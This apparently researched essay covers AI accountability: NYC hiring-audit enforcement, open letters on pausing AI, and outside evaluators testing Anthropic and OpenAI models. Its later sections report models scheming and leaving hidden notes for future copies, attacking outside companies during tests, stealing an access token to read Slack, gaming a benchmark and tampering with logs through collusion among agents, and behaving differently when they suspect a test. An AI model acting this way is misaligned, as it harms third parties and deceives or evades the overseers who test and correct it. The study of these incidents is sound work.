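When voluntary disclosure is patchy, a government can require it, as New York City did for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

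For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers, looking as a job applicant would for the audit reports and notices that New York City requires of employers who use automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than one employer in twenty had a report, but the rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law.

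Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company that publishes nothing has bad results, so companies don't face the pressure to disclose that this assumption would create. Publishing also carries a legal risk, since a report showing that a tool favours one group could help a rejected applicant to sue, and an employer that expects nobody to check can avoid that risk by not publishing.

Few people checked whether employers complied with New York City's Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced it. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's own agency had found one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $548,000 at the top rate. If the city catches one violation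 in 17, the expected cost falls to about $32,000. The lower figure assumes that all 17 were real violations and that the city would fine an employer for every day, which would be unusually strict.

The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. A law could avoid this problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement, including those that use no AI tools. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the law by not filing, and a regulator could investigate false statements.

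### The pause letter and the pacing letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.

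No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had said otherwise, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. So for a while OpenAI was doing part of what the letter asked, but apparently for its own reasons. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July.

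Governments became more active after the letter. The White House obtained its first commitments four months later, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety in November, though neither produced a pause. The letter drew wide press attention to the risks and may have made it easier for officials to act. But officials also had other reasons to take an interest. ChatGPT had already become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter appeared.

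Employees of several AI developers published the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), over 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

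OpenAI backed the idea in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools for doing so. This was a much warmer reception than the 2023 pause letter received, but the request was also much easier to grant. The 2023 letter asked companies to give up six months of progress immediately, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to prepare for a possible later decision, so companies could agree without changing their plans.

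The companies had also begun to move before the letter appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause development |
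| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |

Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism came almost eight weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. OpenAI's statement came after both the letter and the company's own disclosure of a serious incident, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. The letter may have encouraged Amodei's later commitment to outside evaluators, but he had signed it and his company already favoured a slowdown mechanism, so the commitment is not evidence that outsiders changed his mind. The partial slowdowns in training that Cotra describes followed a run of incidents, which suggests that companies respond more to their own models' failures than to petitions.

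The Future of Life Institute is sceptical of the companies' new support for a pause. It observes that they would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has promised to stop first. This position is reasonable for a company facing competitors, but it requires nothing of the company until those conditions are met, and the same companies were weakening their promises to pause alone. An outside body that wants to know whether a letter has worked should therefore check whether any company has given something up.

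### Which companies respond, and to which audiences

Business customers seem to care more than consumers about what a developer discloses. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers scored even lower. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made it.

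Competition at the frontier probably matters as much. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not train the most capable models, so their methods are less valuable to rivals. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantages. Amazon's score also suggests that competition matters. The company sells mainly to businesses but is also one of the largest developers, and it scored 39, close to Google's 41 and far below the other three business suppliers.

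The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, scores can lead a low-ranked large company to improve but will rarely lead it to outdo its peers. Meta's record shows that even this improvement is unreliable. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, records that Meta failed the institute's first safety index. By 2026 Meta had climbed to a D+, but its transparency score had meanwhile fallen by half. A desire for better scores can't explain both changes, but a change in Meta's business plans might.

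Some companies hardly respond at all. Midjourney, which makes image generators, and xAI tied for the lowest transparency score, at 14 points, and neither sent the researchers a report. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

Officials respond more slowly but may matter more in the end. Wan and colleagues say that lawmakers drew on the first transparency index when they wrote the EU AI Act's disclosure requirements. A company that ignores a score may later have to answer the same questions by law. Critics therefore have a reason to choose questions that a regulator could require companies to answer. New York's experience suggests that someone must also have the staff to check the answers.

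Less is known about employees than about any other audience. Publicity about dangerous American workplaces seems to have been effective because of unionised workers, and more than a thousand AI employees have now put their names to a concern about safety. But those employees were asking for government help, often alongside their own executives, and nobody has shown that researchers avoid a company because it received a poor grade. Someone could test this by comparing resignations and rejected job offers at high-graded and low-graded companies before and after each edition of the safety index.

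## What changed after outside experts tested models before release

Some outside experts test a model before its launch, by agreement with the developer, so they can report problems while the developer can still postpone the release. Developers and evaluators have published enough about a handful of these tests to show what the experts found and what the developer then decided.

### How a test runs

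OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts that outside testers agree to before they start. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay every tester, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

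The developer then supplies a saved version of the model, which may differ from the one it eventually sells. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do need a version without its usual safeguards. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. It has also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model deliberately underperforms in a test, its chain of thought may be the only place where this shows.

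Developers give outside testers anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of that model, and full-speed access with a visible chain of thought for only two of them. The same amount of time allows less testing as models take on longer tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to complete a cyber test from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators can run many copies of a test at once, but if they want to study a result, adjust the test and try again, they can fit only two runs of that length into four days.

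Testers usually bring their own tasks, and some simulate a workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research.

The testers send their results to the company, which often summarises them in the system card it publishes at launch. The testers' own reports tend to come later. The table compares launch dates with the dates of four reports listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* or published on the institute's site.

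| Model | Launch | UK AISI's report | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 |

Customers were already using each model when the report appeared, so the report could not create public pressure over the decision to launch. Before publication, the institute's influence depended on what it told the company or other parts of government in private.

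### Why developers invite testers

OpenAI says outside assessments protect it against blind spots and confirmation bias, and help the public trust its safety work. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum described three uses for these assessments. Outsiders can check a developer's own tests by repeating them or examining the reasoning, try different methods, and supply expertise or extra staff. A developer may need that expertise when, for example, a test involves classified knowledge about weapons.

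The developer still decides in each case. The Frontier Model Forum presents outside assessment as an addition to internal safety work, and lets the developer choose when to do it and how deep it goes. OpenAI says outside input has shaped its release decisions, but it does not name a launch that a tester stopped or postponed. In its examples, testers added evidence to an assessment or improved the company's methods.

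### Advice against release, and repairs to safeguards

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research for testing. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. In some tests it tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought such attempts would probably have failed in practice.

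Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and largely agreed with it. In its own tests, the company had found that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions. It attributed this partly to training data it had accidentally left out. It trained the model further and released a later version.

The version that worried Apollo never reached customers, but Apollo's advice may not have been the reason. Anthropic already knew about a closely related fault, and developers routinely replace early versions, so it might have made the same repair without Apollo. Apollo did not formally test the later version. Anthropic ran similar tests itself and shared examples of the results, so no outsider confirmed the fix.

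Companies have given outsiders clearer credit for repairs to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses reported by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it found the flaws in the released product.

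UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to get around the filters meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining the filters. Anthropic said that one technique the institutes found led it to restructure its safeguards, because a narrow patch would have left similar attacks possible.

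These repairs are good evidence of influence, since a specific report came before each fix and the companies had no obvious reason to credit outsiders falsely. The repairs cost the companies relatively little, because the products stayed on sale. They also did not settle the matter, since in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for finding general ways round even the best-defended systems.

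An outside review can also change a developer's tests. Before releasing the downloadable model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results. In response, OpenAI changed the final procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. The review gave OpenAI better evidence for a release it could not undo, but OpenAI does not say whether the review made the release less likely.

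Some changes have no published explanation. In its earlier rounds of testing, UK AISI often found that models refused to help with safety research. These refusals had almost disappeared when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have acted on the finding, or other training may have reduced the refusals as a side effect.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its system card included serious findings from outside testers. UK AISI had given the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects. For example, it created false identities to persuade a project's developers to accept malicious code. OpenAI reports that such attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when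 the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

Other AI models simulated the internet, so the attacks reached nobody. UK AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such activity. The result shows what the model attempted, and customers who use the model with the filters on should see much less of this activity.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) added that Astra did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary of the UK findings did not include this comparison, which the institute may have completed after launch. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Both results can be right,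 since a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. But people who read only the launch document would have got a more favourable impression of Astra than those who waited for the institute's report.

Apollo's findings were more favourable. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the test was short and Astra's output often included statements that it might be in a test. OpenAI published this caveat and released the model.

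According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would initially have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The company had also tightened security around the model inside its own offices. OpenAI said it took these steps because its own early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also cited lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. Outside testers may have strengthened the case for these restrictions, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the case began with them.

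The same problem affects UK AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI spent five months building it. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

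UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so OpenAI could have seen the results before launch. But it had already rated the weaker GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September, so it would probably have given GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating anyway. The results made it harder for anyone, including OpenAI, to argue later that the rating was too cautious. They also gave officials a reason to act, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

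Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* how OpenAI's model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting such flaws to the people responsible for the software, who can fix them whatever OpenAI decides to do with the model.

### Why testing the final version comes too late

If outsiders find a fault in the last week before launch, the developer can still block certain requests, limit who gets access, or delay the launch. Retraining the model would take longer and produce a new version that needs testing again. Developers are therefore more likely to respond to a late finding by adding fixes around the model than by changing the model itself.

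A late test also misses any harm the model does during internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. In OpenAI's simulation of internal tasks, 34 of 54,218 runs with Astra received a serious flag. In one, the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. At that rate, 10,000 such tasks a day would produce about six serious flags daily before the model's release.

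The reasoning of earlier versions may also be easier to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during training. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as without certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this skill could more easily keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

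In 2024 UK AISI suggested testing at several points during a model's development and use, such as when it surpasses earlier models during training or is given a new tool after release. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs as well. It concedes that a developer understands its own training far better than an outsider can, but argues that a specialist group could learn to spot scheming by reviewing training at several companies, and could protect trade secrets by reporting only its conclusion. This would work only if such reviews became normal, since a group that saw only one developer's training would have nothing to compare it with.

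Testing only early versions also has a drawback, because the advice is about a model nobody will use. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 came early enough for Anthropic to retrain the model, so it did not apply to the version Anthropic released. But if an outside body tests only the final version, its advice comes when it is hardest to follow. Testing both early and final versions takes more time than most evaluators get, which is one argument for placing them inside the company.

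### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass the test and still be dangerous. Models now commonly suspect they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure comes from the work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Apollo found similar reasoning in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

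Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If it suspects 96% of them, they will measure 0.4%, and a team that runs 100 trials has about a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. This is an extreme case, because a model can mention that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But some experimental evidence suggests that suspicion affects behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing models' awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding awareness made it rarer.

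OpenAI tried to find out whether Astra did well because it recognised that it was being tested. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on simulated tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that recognising tests explains the whole improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos doing this.

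Replaying real work can make tests more convincing. OpenAI built its simulation from employees' own sessions, and Astra's reasoning there mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs, far less often than in Apollo's artificial settings. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that outsiders are at a disadvantage if they cannot use the company's records. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that METR, Apollo and CAISI all lack the time and access that rigorous testing needs. Apollo Research (2026) also asks for deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

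A model's belief that its setting is fake now does much less to excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the setting is fake.

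Outside testers can therefore still give developers strong reasons to hold a model back, but they are becoming less able to reassure anyone that a model is safe. This is awkward for developers who invite them mainly for that reassurance. If a model suspected a test in nearly every case, a clean result gives a regulator or an insurer little assurance, and the developer should not treat it as permission to launch.

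### The cases that nobody publishes

None of these published cases shows a developer cancelling or postponing a finished model's launch because of an outside test. This may never happen, but the contracts would also make it hard to see. OpenAI's published terms make the outputs of its unreleased models confidential. If a tester persuades the company to abandon a version, that version stays unreleased and the tester cannot publish the evidence without permission, so the most successful warnings are among the least likely to become public.

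Failures can stay hidden in the same way, because a developer that rejects a tester's advice has little reason to publicise it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, but it did so when it had a repaired version to offer, which was the easiest time to be open. Testers' public statements are selective as well. By December 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but its blog listed only three posts whose titles or summaries named a model tested before release. Many of the other systems were probably already on sale when it studied them, and some findings appeared in developers' system cards. But outsiders still cannot tell how often the institute raised a serious concern or what happened next.

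These cases show that outsiders have found real faults and that companies sometimes fix safeguards within days of hearing about them. But because of how the cases were chosen, nobody can calculate a success rate from them. To learn how often a warning changes a launch, outsiders would need a count of all the tests, including the uneventful ones. Each year, a government institute could publish, without naming any company, how many models it tested before release, how many times it advised delay or further safeguards, and how many models developers launched unchanged despite that advice.

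## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A tester given three days with a nearly finished model cannot watch the company train it or see what it has been doing for the company's engineers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to show a few evaluators more. METR had already done short jobs on companies' internal systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in March METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

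### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and said its agents had been trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, The Decoder reported. A week later, METR set out how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It wanted companies to log every incident and examine the worst closely, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

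OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the team's findings. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.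 Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, and stealing the answers was at most a secondary aim.

The difference affects the remedy. A company that accepted the first explanation might only guard its answer keys better, which would do little about agents that already had a way to cheat and were trying to get it past the scorer. The investigators gave OpenAI, and everyone else, a better explanation of the fault than OpenAI's original one.

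If all three people worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had about seven minutes per agent, so they could not have read most of the records closely. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond the cuts METR marked in the text. OpenAI had also defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. By contrast, an American air crash investigator can demand an airline's records by law, and the airline cannot choose which hours the investigation covers.

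METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident and the findings to the US Senate on 30 September. OpenAI has since added tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, but it may have done so without the findings, since the break-in alone gave it ample reason.

### The September pledges

In September, Amodei promised evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on the 12th. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI made related promises under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government.

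On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) put the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Faculty's work would include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and checking for misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that the developer did not intend.

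Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic would, awkwardly, pay the firm while telling the public that pooled or government money would be better.

Publication caused more trouble than payment. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. But until at least 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, whose account is relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies feared that people working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. Ideas under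 discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two developers at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Newer evaluators need its approval to publish until they are familiar with its models.

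That last rule may be sensible for catching beginners' errors, but it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who are least able to object. A new organisation that has yet to publish its first report probably can't complain in public and expect people to listen, as an established one can.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Barring evaluators from working at more than one developer would reduce the risk, but it would also stop them from comparing one company's training or monitoring with another's, which is much of what a specialist evaluator has to offer.

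### METR's review of the misalignment case

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They would publish their own risk assessments, and Anthropic would have no veto. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators.

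METR's next publication about Anthropic, five days later, came from an older and much weaker arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only one piece of evidence, the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's checks.

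The document under review, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives several reasons for thinking catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

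Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the covert skills, a 5% chance that it is badly misaligned, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2%. If a stronger model has a 90% chance of having the covert skills, and the chances of misalignment and safeguard failure stay the same, the combined chance rises ninefold to 1.8%.

METR's agreement with Anthropic rested mostly on the models' limited capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, but they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Agreement on this basis will not hold as models improve, so a regulator or insurer who read only that METR had agreed would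 be far too reassured.

Private access mattered here too. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could report that judgement to readers, who could not examine the examples.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR published two more reviews of Anthropic on 5 November, after much deeper access than before. They concern automated research, in which AI helps to build stronger AI. If that process speeds up enough, a company could develop several generations of models before outsiders had assessed the first.

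In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence on this subject, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's own earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR had a team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, for eleven weeks from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. The team studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)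 adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Between May and August, METR went from criticising a survey to reading training metrics. This is roughly the change one would hope for after a critical review, but Anthropic may have planned to give METR this access anyway, since it was also preparing a new risk report and its models were doing more of the research.

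Most of the METR team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

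Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its recent models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. An evaluator confined to one company would have had trouble noticing the gap.

METR also attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

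In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The overall speedup could still be much smaller. Suppose developing a better model used to take 100 days, with 55 spent on tasks that AI now makes 12 times faster and 45 spent waiting for training runs and results. The 55 days would shrink to under 5 and the 45 would remain, so the whole process would take about 50 days, half as long as before.

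Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR reports that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content. The contract let METR say whether its findings depended on redacted material, but METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Amodei's pledge had held in a narrow sense, since METR published its main findings without Anthropic editing them. But a finding published without its evidence is much easier for opponents to dismiss and for enthusiasts to exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, presented METR's loose "would not be surprised" range as a confidence interval. He then noted that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, with AI building its own successors, less than a year away.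 The extrapolation depends heavily on whether bottlenecks will slow the process, and he complained about the redactions on that point.

Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts is that the details could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, spreading the details would be bad for everyone. It is also very convenient for a company with competitors. METR could judge whether a given cut protected the public or only the company, and it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

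### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One sentence in the August report shows what private access can add. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), written for investors, repeated that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast.

The private version, which Brinsa quotes, was much less firm. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to call this roughly two than less than two.

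If the best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% chance that the true value is between about 1.5 and 2.6, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance, perhaps to a third. A reader of the public sentence would have guessed a chance close to zero. That difference matters to an official deciding whether to prepare for faster AI development.

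None of this makes the public sentence false, and METR's later figures are compatible with it. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast in October and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But the sentence's apparent precision was misleading, and an outsider could not have detected this without the private report.

In the same August report, Anthropic changed its definition of the early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the July models might already have crossed. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders should check a change made when models are close to the threshold, as METR did in its review.

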